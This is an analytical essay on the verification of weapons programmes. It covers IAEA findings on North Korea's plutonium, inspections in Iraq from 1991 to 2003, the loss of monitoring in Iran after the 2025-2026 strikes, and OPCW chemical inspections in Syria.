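North Korea also promised openness. Its foreign minister said the IAEA could "see anything it likes", including places not on the official list (Los Angeles Times, 1992). In May 1992, North Korea declared its nuclear material and showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, another material for bombs. It said it had extracted all of it in a single run in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods.

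The IAEA found that the mix of isotopes in North Korea's separated plutonium matched neither the plutonium left in the waste nor the declared history of the fuel. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor is running, and a plant extracts it by dissolving the used fuel and separating the plutonium from the waste. Traces of plutonium remain in the waste. They come from the same fuel as the separated plutonium, so both should contain the same mix of isotopes. That mix depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, because more of the plutonium-239 turns into heavier isotopes such as plutonium-240 over time.

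Americium content also shows when plutonium was separated. One plutonium isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and separation removes any americium already present. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed one year after separation, and nearly 14% after three years. Traces from a single run in 1990 should all give the same date, but the IAEA's analyses pointed to several runs.

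Inspectors got some of the evidence by wiping surfaces with a cloth and analysing the particles it picked up, a technique called swipe sampling. North Korea allowed this, though it did not have to. Hooper and his colleagues think its officials had no idea how much the samples could reveal, because the technique had improved so quickly during the work in Iraq.

Chemical analysis could show that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing, because the mix of isotopes is the same in a gram as in a kilogram from the same batch. The IAEA said it did not know whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. A few grams would have been useful only for research, while several kilograms would have been enough for a bomb.

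Measuring the waste from the undeclared runs would have helped to settle the amount. American satellite images showed two places where North Korea might have stored it. One resembled a waste site in Iraq, which had also received Soviet nuclear technology. Successive pictures showed the North Korean site being covered with earth and planted with trees. On 9 February 1993, Blix requested access to both places under a clause for special inspections that the IAEA had hardly ever used. According to a United Nations record, North Korea agreed to continue discussing the inconsistencies but declined to open the sites. After seeing the satellite pictures, the IAEA's board backed Blix on 25 February and gave North Korea a month to comply. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal in June, before it took effect, but did not open the sites.

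The reactor's fuel rods offered a second way to find the amount. Measuring how long they had been in use could have shown whether North Korea had already removed an earlier load and extracted the plutonium from it. To do this, inspectors had to select particular rods and know where each one had sat in the reactor. In May 1994, as North Korea was unloading the fuel, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that this opportunity would be gone "within days". North Korea continued unloading without setting aside the rods inspectors needed, and the IAEA lost its best remaining way of reconstructing what the reactor had produced.

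North Korea's refusal was evidence that it had something to hide, but not of how much. A government hiding 50 grams might refuse for the same reasons as one hiding five kilograms. The refusal also brought little punishment. In an October 1994 agreement, the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and new reactors in return for freezing its plants. The IAEA could check the freeze, but the question of past production was postponed. It was still unresolved in December 2002, when North Korea announced that it would expel the last two inspectors. The Nautilus Institute records that North Korea expelled them and that it announced its final withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003.

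### What force uncovered in Iraq

Iraq was already a member of the NPT, and the IAEA had inspected it throughout the 1980s. Hooper says in the PNNL oral history that inspectors could enter only four locations at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad with hundreds of buildings. Every branch of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme began at Tuwaitha. Jacques Baute, a French weapons expert who later led the nuclear inspections, adds that inspectors came twice a year, in April and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other purposes between visits.

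In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered the country to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was in charge, and an IAEA Action Team handled the nuclear side. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, question anyone, take documents and use any equipment they wanted. Iraq had no say over their nationality. Baute calls these "dream conditions for verification". The Security Council expected the main steps to take weeks, but inspectors were still at work 12 years later.

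Iraq's first nuclear declaration was about a page long and listed only what the IAEA already knew. The first inspection team photographed a large plant at Tarmiya, which Iraq said had nothing to do with uranium. An American veteran of the wartime atomic bomb project studied the photographs and said that one hall was for enriching uranium to about 5% and the other for enriching it further. The second team chased trucks that were leaving a site. While Iraqi soldiers fired shots, the team photographed a huge round magnet on one of the trucks, which came from a calutron, a machine that separates isotopes with magnets. By the third visit, in July, Iraq had produced a new declaration that confirmed what the American had said about the plant.

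Iraq still denied that it had been designing a bomb. In September 1991, inspectors acting on American intelligence raided two office buildings before dawn. On the first day, Iraq made them return the papers they had collected. On the second day, they refused to hand anything over, and Iraqi forces kept them in a car park for several days. By then the inspectors had sent out two progress reports that described the weapons programme in detail. According to Baute, Iraq was moving its most damaging papers from place to place, and the inspectors succeeded because a human source revealed the current location fast enough for them to use their right of entry. They needed their right to search any building in Iraq to act on the tip, but it would have been little help if they had not known which building to choose.

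Other discoveries came from routine work. When inspectors found a foreign machine tool, they wrote down its serial number and asked the manufacturer what else it had sold to Iraq. If the company had sold five and the inspectors had seen one, they asked Iraq where the other four were. This gave them a list of equipment from a source other than Iraq, though it did not cover the calutrons, because Iraq had made almost everything for them domestically.

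The inspectors' formal powers did not make Iraq cooperate. Iraq sent spokesmen who did not understand the work they were describing. Some of the world's best centrifuge experts could not understand the Iraqi design for about two years, until Iraq produced the right engineer, who explained it in five minutes. Hooper thinks that access to such people from the start would have cut the work on the centrifuges from four years to four months.

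### The defector

In August 1995, Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan after a family quarrel. He was the son-in-law of Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, and had run the country's weapons programmes. Iraq blamed him for all the earlier obstruction and released a mass of documents it had withheld. It also admitted that Al Atheer, which inspectors had destroyed in 1992 on their own judgment, was a laboratory for designing nuclear weapons.

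The biological programme was the bigger surprise. A month before Kamel defected, UNSCOM pressed Iraq into admitting that it had produced biological agents. Iraq admitted to loading them into bombs and missile warheads only after he left. Coe and Vaynman, using the findings of the post-war survey, write that Iraq kept most of the programme hidden until the defection, which gives the inspectors slightly too little credit. Still, four years of the most intrusive inspections since the Second World War had failed to expose the programme fully.

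Baute warns against overrating defectors, who he says supplied a limited share of what the inspectors learned. A defector is most useful when he can point to something inspectors can go and see. Kamel also told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. This was largely true and far more important than anything else he said, but it gave inspectors nothing to go and see. The interview had its own problems. When UNSCOM's interpreter came in, Kamel demanded that he leave, saying "He works for me!" Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and his own clan killed him within days.

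### Inspectors and spies

Iraq had grounds for its complaint that the inspectors were spying for the United States. Kelley, an American deputy leader of the Action Team, writes that almost all of the team's early American members came from the intelligence branch of the US Department of Energy. Before entering Iraq, inspectors spent several days at a centre in Bahrain, where Western intelligence officers briefed them, and they returned there for questioning when they came out. The Action Team depended on national intelligence services because the IAEA had no centrifuge specialists of its own and the services had the serial numbers that the team was searching for.

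The more serious allegation was that the United States used the inspections to try to bring down the government. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Iraqi office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, and some of the buildings that inspectors most wanted to search were palaces where he slept. In captured recordings of his meetings, officials worry that the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

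American officials generally took obstruction at the palaces as a sign of hidden weapons. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely Saddam would have been to block inspectors if he had no hidden weapons. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Iraq is hiding weapons, and a 90% chance that it would block a palace visit if it were. If the chance of a refusal without hidden weapons is only 10%, a refusal raises the observer's estimate to 90%. If that chance is 80%, because Saddam would block the visit out of fear, a refusal raises the estimate only to about 53%.

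Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that Iraq resisted the most intrusive inspections because of this danger, not because it had something to hide. Their argument fits the later years better than the earlier ones. Until 1995, Iraq was hiding a biological programme, papers and people, and its soldiers had fired shots around trucks that were carrying calutron parts. This history gave the Americans some reason to see the later disputes over access to the palaces as further concealment.

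In December 1998, the inspectors left Iraq hours before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them back. Kelley describes Iraq as throwing them out, but they had already gone. In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, whose inspectors had been on loan from governments, with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. For nearly four years, UNMOVIC and the IAEA could do no more than follow the news and look at satellite pictures. Kelley says governments gave them almost no information in this period.

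### The return and the post-war survey

Inspectors returned in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade, and Iraq now opened even the palaces to them. The nuclear team searched the records of Iraqi trading companies to see what the country had been buying, and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. According to Kelley, much of the intelligence that governments supplied consisted of ten-year-old suspicions that inspectors had dealt with long before. Kelley was not a neutral source, since he had worked on the case for years, but later findings supported him. UNMOVIC also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, would not tell the Security Council that none existed, because Iraq still could not account for all the weapons it had made. The invasion began in March 2003.

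The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country under military occupation and reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. In Coe and Vaynman's summary of the report, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but intended to resume them once sanctions ended. The inspectors had been right about the nuclear programme. They had also been right not to claim that Iraq had a chemical or biological stockpile, though they had been unable to rule one out.

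### Destroyed without records

Iraq had caused much of this uncertainty itself. In the summer of 1991, it secretly destroyed a large part of its chemical and biological weapons and kept few records. It later claimed, for example, that it had poured away all of its roughly 8,500 litres of anthrax. In January 2003, Blix told the Security Council that he had seen no convincing evidence of this.

A monitor trying to close such an account has to work out

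$$R = M - U - D,$$

where $R$ is what remains, $M$ what the host made, $U$ what it used and $D$ what it destroyed. Suppose the evidence puts production between 9,000 and 11,000 litres, and inspectors can confirm that the host used or destroyed 6,000. On paper, between 3,000 and 5,000 litres are still missing, even if the host actually poured away every drop. Searching another hundred buildings and finding nothing makes a hidden stock less likely, but it does not change any number in the account. The only things that could are records, physical remains or credible witnesses.

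South Africa had also destroyed its weapons in secret, but inspectors could still weigh most of the uranium. In Iraq, they could dig up and count bomb fragments but could not measure liquid that had soaked into the ground years before. Even honest officials could not produce records that had never been written, and any that suddenly turned up would have looked forged.

Interviews weren't much more help, because a scientist who truthfully said that the anthrax was gone would have sounded the same as one who was following orders. Baute conducted dozens of interviews and made it a rule never to tell an Iraqi scientist that he was lying, because the man was "on duty". In 2002 the Security Council allowed inspectors to interview scientists abroad, but Baute saw little point in it, since most of their relatives would have stayed in Iraq.

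The inspectors made the same mistake on a smaller scale. In 1991 and 1992, the Action Team feared that its mandate would soon end and hurried to destroy what it found, including carbon-fibre centrifuge parts that no one had yet studied to learn how the Iraqi designs had developed. When inspectors later asked about such equipment, Iraqi officials could reply that the team should already know the answer because it had destroyed the equipment.

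### Did inspection work?

Defenders of the inspections point out that the weapons were gone. By the end of 1992, wartime bombing and the inspectors had destroyed most of Iraq's nuclear facilities, and the Action Team had accounted for or removed the highly enriched uranium. From 1994 it kept a permanent team in the country, which carried out about 1,500 visits and interviews over four years, many of them to check that machine tools were still where they should be. Iraq did not rebuild, but the inspections were only part of the reason, because sanctions also made rebuilding difficult. Iraq had also destroyed many of the weapons itself, in secret, presumably because it expected inspectors to find them.

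The opposite view is that inspections in Iraq failed because they did not reassure other governments, which is their purpose. Coe and Vaynman report that the American intelligence agencies' belief in 2002 that Iraq's weapons programmes were continuing rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had been good at hiding things in the past, so the agencies were not surprised to find no direct evidence. For an observer who reasons this way, finding nothing at another site is only weak evidence that the programmes have ended.

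The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that inspections could not have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors watching every possible site would have satisfied Washington, and that the Iraq Survey Group did this at modest cost. But the survey is a poor comparison because it took place after an invasion had brought down the government, when it could detain and question officials who no longer feared Saddam. No government still in power will offer inspectors those conditions.

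Neither view covers the whole case, because the nuclear question was much easier to answer than the biological one. Enriching uranium took large buildings, a lot of electricity and equipment with serial numbers. By 1997, the IAEA could tell the Security Council that it had a "coherent picture" of the nuclear programme and that further investigation was bringing diminishing returns. It never claimed that Iraq's declaration was complete, and Baute thinks no declaration can be. Anthrax can be grown in a small building with ordinary laboratory equipment, and UNMOVIC had no comparable way of showing that the missing litres no longer existed.

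Even the nuclear account was incomplete. In 2012, the IAEA concluded that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material. Two years later, Iraq reported some kilograms of uranium compounds in Mosul that, according to Kelley, the IAEA had apparently not known about. The discovery caused little alarm because hardly anyone still suspected Iraq of wanting a bomb.

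## Nuclear monitoring in Iran

In South Africa, North Korea and Iraq, the IAEA arrived late and had to reconstruct what had already happened. In Iran, it kept a nearly complete running account of the declared uranium until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants. By November 2026, inspectors did not know how much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium still existed or where it was.

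### What inspectors could once do

The NPT requires every member without nuclear weapons to have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and Iran has had one since 1974. Iran must report its nuclear material, supply the designs of its nuclear facilities and let inspectors check both. Inspectors weigh and sample uranium, put seals on containers that should stay shut between visits, and leave cameras running where someone could move material. Almost all of this happens at places Iran has declared. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location.

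A separate rule governs how early a host country must tell the IAEA about a new plant. The rule originally required the host to send the design 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under the revised version, which Iran accepted in 2003, the host must send the design as soon as it decides to build.

The Additional Protocol, which grew out of the IAEA's troubles in Iraq and North Korea, is an optional agreement meant to help inspectors check that a host country's declarations are complete. The host also has to declare activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit places not on the host's list of facilities, usually with a day's notice. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that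 Iran applied it voluntarily until February 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021.

During the second period, in 2019 and 2020, inspectors took samples at three sites that Iran had not declared. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, reports that the samples still held traces of nuclear work that Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s. The inspectors concluded that Iran's declaration had been incomplete. But they also thought that the material and equipment might have been moved around the end of 2003, and they never found out where.

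The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six other governments and the European Union went further. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors got electronic seals that reported whether anyone had opened them, and gauges on the pipes at Natanz, the main enrichment site, that continuously measured how enriched the gas was. Inspectors also monitored the workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge. Enrichment plants need centrifuges, so a reliable count of these parts would make a secret plant much harder to equip. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of applying the protocol and monitoring the deal at €10.4 million a year.

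The deal also set a time limit for disputes over suspicious sites, which the arrangements in North Korea had lacked. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access within 14 days, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven more days to decide what Iran must do. Five votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision together. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. Critics thought this gave Iran too much time to clean up a site. The three sites suggest that uranium traces are very hard to remove, but Iran could move a computer or a rig for testing explosives on the first night.

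### Ten bombs' worth of uranium

The IAEA measures diversion in significant quantities, each roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. For highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more), a significant quantity is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. The IAEA also sets timeliness goals for how soon inspectors should detect that a significant quantity is missing. The goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) notes, because a state could turn it into bomb parts within weeks. The goal for low-enriched uranium is a year.

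On 13 June 2025, by the IAEA's estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons had ever made any. The uranium was in the form of a compound with fluorine, uranium hexafluoride, but the figure counts only the uranium. So the stock contained about

$$440.9 \times 0.60 \approx 264.5 \text{ kg of uranium-235},$$

and

$$\frac{264.5}{25} \approx 10.6 \text{ significant quantities}.$$

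Daily Sabah's *UN watchdog urges Iran to allow overdue uranium verification* gives a similar estimate of about ten weapons. Iran would probably enrich the uranium to about 90% before using it in weapons, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60%.

Just before the bombing, inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms in Iran's declared stock of 60% enriched uranium. The unverified eight kilograms contained less than five kilograms of uranium-235, about a fifth of what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

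The one-month goal means inspectors should check this stock about every four weeks. If they came every three months, Iran could remove a significant quantity the day after a visit and have nearly three months to work on it.

Each visit also has to cover most of the stock, because a bomb's worth of uranium fits into so few containers. Rauf calculates that about 440 kilograms would fit into as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across. Each cylinder would then hold about 28 kilograms of uranium, so two would be enough to hold a significant quantity, which is about 42 kilograms at 60% enrichment. If Iran had emptied two of the 16 and refilled them with something else, inspectors would have to measure the contents of 12 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

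Before the strikes, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By 13 November 2026, inspectors had not checked Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% for 17 months.

### How the access shrank

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran later responded by cutting back the monitoring. On 23 February 2021, it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the early-notice rule and the deal's extra monitoring. Some cameras kept running for a while, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over only once sanctions ended. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran over the undeclared uranium traces, Iran had 27 of the deal's cameras removed.

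Ordinary inspections continued, so inspectors could still measure the uranium at the declared enrichment plants, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran told the agency the same day that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and agreed to an immediate visit. Inspectors were due on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency and let the country's Supreme National Security Council decide which inspections to allow.

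The first attempt to restore access partly succeeded. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August, and on 9 September the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for the other sites. Iran promised a report on the bombed facilities, but Rauf points out that the agreement gave no date for it. Later that month, Britain, France and Germany brought back the United Nations sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. On 20 November, the IAEA's board voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, to demand full compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

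Iran still allowed some visits. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility that held nuclear material at least once, but none of the bombed ones. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again and the inspections stopped. In June, the IAEA regained access to Bushehr, and the American and Iranian governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that the United States resumed its attacks three weeks after signing.

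In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) argued that more than a year of patience had not improved Iran's cooperation. But patience had brought inspectors back to the undamaged sites, though not to the uranium that mattered most. Pressure had a worse record. Iran responded to the board's criticism in 2022 by removing cameras, and to the board's November 2025 resolution by ending the Cairo agreement. By late 2026, other governments had few penalties left to threaten, since sanctions were back and the plants had already been bombed.

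### What inspectors know in late 2026

| Subject | Last direct check | What the IAEA can establish by November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bushehr power plant | September 2026 | Whether the declared fuel is there |
| Other undamaged facilities holding nuclear material | Between October 2025 and February 2026 | Their condition at the last visit |
| Stock enriched to 60% | June 2025 | Neither its size nor its location |
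| Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants | June 2025 | Damage and movement above ground, but not the purpose of the movement |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never | Not even its exact location |
| Centrifuge workshops | February 2021 | No current count of centrifuges |
| Undeclared places | February 2021, under the Additional Protocol | No assurance that they hold no nuclear material |

Satellite images fill few of these gaps. In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show whether the vehicles were carrying building materials or cylinders of uranium. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material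 from peaceful activity*, but no inspector had been able to check.

In November 2026 Grossi reported that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). This does not mean the IAEA found that Iran had diverted uranium. Najafi stresses that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of even one gram, but this gives little reassurance about a period when inspectors could not see the stock.

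### Why new cameras would not close the gap

If Iran let the IAEA reinstall all its cameras, they would record only what happened from then on. Inspectors would still need a new baseline that accounts for what survived the bombing, what Iran had moved or used, and anything it had made since.

The 60% stock would be easiest to verify if Iran presented the original cylinders. Rauf notes that the IAEA has records from late May and early June 2025, including a count of tagged cylinders sorted by quantity and enrichment. Inspectors could check the tags and measure the contents. If both matched the records, the missing months would matter much less for that uranium.

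If some cylinders broke, the uranium would be much harder to account for, because uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and leaves uranium compounds on nearby surfaces. If Iran presented 400 kilograms of the 60% uranium and said the other 40.9 were in the rubble, the missing part would contain 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. To check that claim, inspectors would have to recover and measure uranium scattered through concrete and steel, possibly among unexploded bombs.

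The gap in the centrifuge record is older and may be harder to fill, because the IAEA has no recent inventory to start from. Inspectors could try to reconstruct centrifuge production from purchase records, workshop logs and interviews, much as they did for South Africa's uranium production, but they would need Iran to cooperate as South Africa did.

The two gaps are more worrying together than separately. The missing 60% uranium is more useful for a bomb if there are centrifuges to enrich it further. A secret plant that starts with 60% uranium can be far smaller than Natanz, so a small number of uncounted centrifuges could be enough.

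### A duty to open bombed sites

The IAEA maintains that its safeguards agreement with Iran remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. The agreement requires a special report "without delay" when an unusual incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material. At the board meeting of 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

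Iran replies that the attacks have made inspection impossible. In September Najafi cited two rules from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover obligations that have become impossible to perform and fundamental changes of circumstances. He added that the IAEA had stopped inspecting first, by withdrawing its staff for safety reasons.

The argument that inspection is impossible has some force for a bombed enrichment hall, but not much elsewhere. Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr in June 2026, although an attack that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. For the new plant at Isfahan, the IAEA had offered to start by examining the design information at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Iran could also give a written account of what it knows about its uranium without anyone entering a damaged building. On 29 November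 the organisation's head, Mohammad Eslami, set a different condition, insisting that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear sites*, 2026). Grossi had already said in June 2025 that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. A stronger condemnation might matter politically, but it would not make any damaged building safer to enter.

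### Whether inspection helped the bombers

Iran's more serious argument is that inspection exposes its sites and scientists to attack. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. The IAEA's report of 27 February 2026 described the Isfahan tunnels and the vehicles outside them, and the second round of attacks came the next day. The United States sits on the board that receives these reports, and has offered a reward of $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, including the whereabouts of scientists. Iran complained that the money could tempt inspectors to spy. The CIA's use of inspections in Iraq gives that fear some basis.

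None of this shows that the attackers got their targets from inspectors. Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, but the accusation remains unproven. Exiled opponents of the government had exposed Natanz in 2002, and Western governments exposed Fordow in 2009, so the attackers did not need inspectors to learn either location. The new Isfahan plant is perhaps the best evidence against the accusation. Iran says attackers struck it too, yet the IAEA has never visited it and does not know exactly where it is. If Iran is right about the strike, the attackers either found the plant without inspection data or hit it while bombing something else at Isfahan.

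The argument is stronger when applied to future inspections. An honest list of which cylinders survived, and where they are now, would show the United States and Israel what their bombs had missed and where to aim next. This is an acute case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because disclosing the uranium's location would provide evidence that Iran still has it but also expose it to attack. As with Saddam's palaces, fear of attack could explain Iran's refusal, so the refusal is weak evidence about whether Iran is building a weapon.

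Grossi has suggested "gradual measures", and on 12 November he wrote to Iran that inspectors would work to protect confidential information. Iran could, for example, first report how much uranium survived and reveal its location later, or bring cylinders to an agreed place for measurement. Either step would reduce the risk of exposing the uranium's location, though vehicles leaving a tunnel could still reveal it. According to The Times of Israel, Iran answered that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while the American president was publicly threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities.

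## Chemical sites in Syria and biological sites in the Soviet Union

Inspectors in Iran knew what to look for because uranium enriched to 60% has almost no civilian use. Chemical and biological inspectors often lack that advantage. A factory can make pesticides and nerve agents with much the same reactors and pipes, and a fermenter can grow a vaccine strain one month and anthrax the next. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses this by requiring members to accept detailed inspections, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, does not provide for inspections.

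### Inspecting a chemical plant

The chemical convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules, largely by how much use they have outside weapons. Schedule 1 includes sarin and mustard gas, which have hardly any civilian use. A member may hold no more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, for purposes such as medical research or testing gas masks. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in inks but can be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Chlorine is on none of the lists, and a member can make as much as it likes and breaks the convention only by using or keeping it as a weapon.

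Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague make routine visits to plants that the host has declared. They give at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and can stay for up to 96 hours. For a Schedule 3 plant, they give 120 hours' notice and can stay for up to 24 hours. They compare the equipment and records with the declaration and check that the plant isn't making anything on Schedule 1.

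Routine visits mostly test whether a declaration is correct. Any member can test whether another member's declaration is complete by requesting a challenge inspection anywhere on its territory, and the host cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and with a three-quarters majority.

The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land in the country. Within 12 hours of their landing, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and within 36 hours it must bring the team to the site's edge. The two sides may then argue about exactly where the boundary runs, but the host must let the team inside within 108 hours of landing. Five days can therefore pass between the notice and the team's entry. The team then has 84 hours to inspect.

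Inside the site, the host can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to checking whether a listed chemical is present. Where there are many similar buildings, it can ask the inspectors to pick some at random. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their suspicion another way. Britain rehearsed such inspections at its own military sites before the convention was signed and concluded that even very sensitive sites could accommodate them.

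### Why nobody has used the challenge

No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection in nearly 30 years, even though many openly accused Syria of keeping chemical weapons after 2014. The Syrian case makes it hard to believe that requests are absent because the threat of an inspection deters cheating, or because members can settle doubts by asking each other questions, as supporters of the convention sometimes argue.

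A more convincing explanation is that an inspection that found nothing would hurt the accuser. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that a site holds banned weapons, while other governments put the chance at 40%. If five days' warning gives inspectors only an even chance of finding weapons that were there, a visit that finds nothing lowers the accuser's estimate to 67% and everyone else's to 25%. The accuser would still think the charge was probably true but would find it harder to persuade other governments. Naming the building might also have exposed the source of the accuser's information.

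Governments also have to consider inspection requests aimed at them. American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. The convention allows neither, so the United States would find it awkward to demand full access elsewhere. The longer the procedure goes unused, the more a request looks like an extreme accusation rather than a normal way to settle a doubt.

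### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus killed more than a thousand people. It joined under an agreement between the United States and Russia, while Washington was threatening air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Ships carried the most dangerous of them abroad in 2014, during the civil war. All the declared chemicals that left Syria and all 27 declared production facilities have since been destroyed, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

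This was a large achievement, but it covered only what Syria had declared. From 2014, the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team compared the declaration with samples, documents and interviews. It raised 26 issues and resolved seven. In one case, Syria said a plant had never produced weapons, but the team found evidence that it had made nerve agents or filled munitions with them. The remaining 19 involved what the OPCW called "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that nobody had verified.

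The team depended on Syria for visas, documents and witnesses. In 2021 Syria refused a visa to one of the team's experts, and the talks stalled.

Investigators got further by starting with the attacks. Sarin killed people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, three years after the declared stock had left the country. A joint UN and OPCW investigation concluded that the government was responsible, which would mean it had kept some sarin or the means to make it. After Russia blocked the joint investigation's renewal, an OPCW team took over this kind of work. By January 2026, the team had issued five reports naming those responsible in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Most of the findings were that government forces had used sarin or chlorine, but the team also found that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas. Syria and Russia denied the charges against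 the government.

An inventory can establish little about some weapons, such as chlorine. Stocking sarin is a violation in itself, but chlorine may be meant for treating drinking water, so investigators in the chlorine cases had to show that somebody had dropped it on people.

In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites behind three attacks in March 2017, along with everything else it still had, and to settle the open issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021, the members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote or hold office in the organisation, as the Oman Observer reported. The members later voted to call for a halt to sales of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Damascus 'Rejects' Watchdog Vote Curbing Chemical Exports to Syria*. These were small penalties for a government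 that was fighting for survival and had Russia's protection in the Security Council.

### What inspectors learned after Assad fell

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. OPCW teams visited a dozen sites around Damascus in March and April 2025, including parts of the research centre long suspected of running Syria's chemical weapons programme, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but the OPCW now had information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved. By May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 locations, and at least four looked like places that Syria should have declared.

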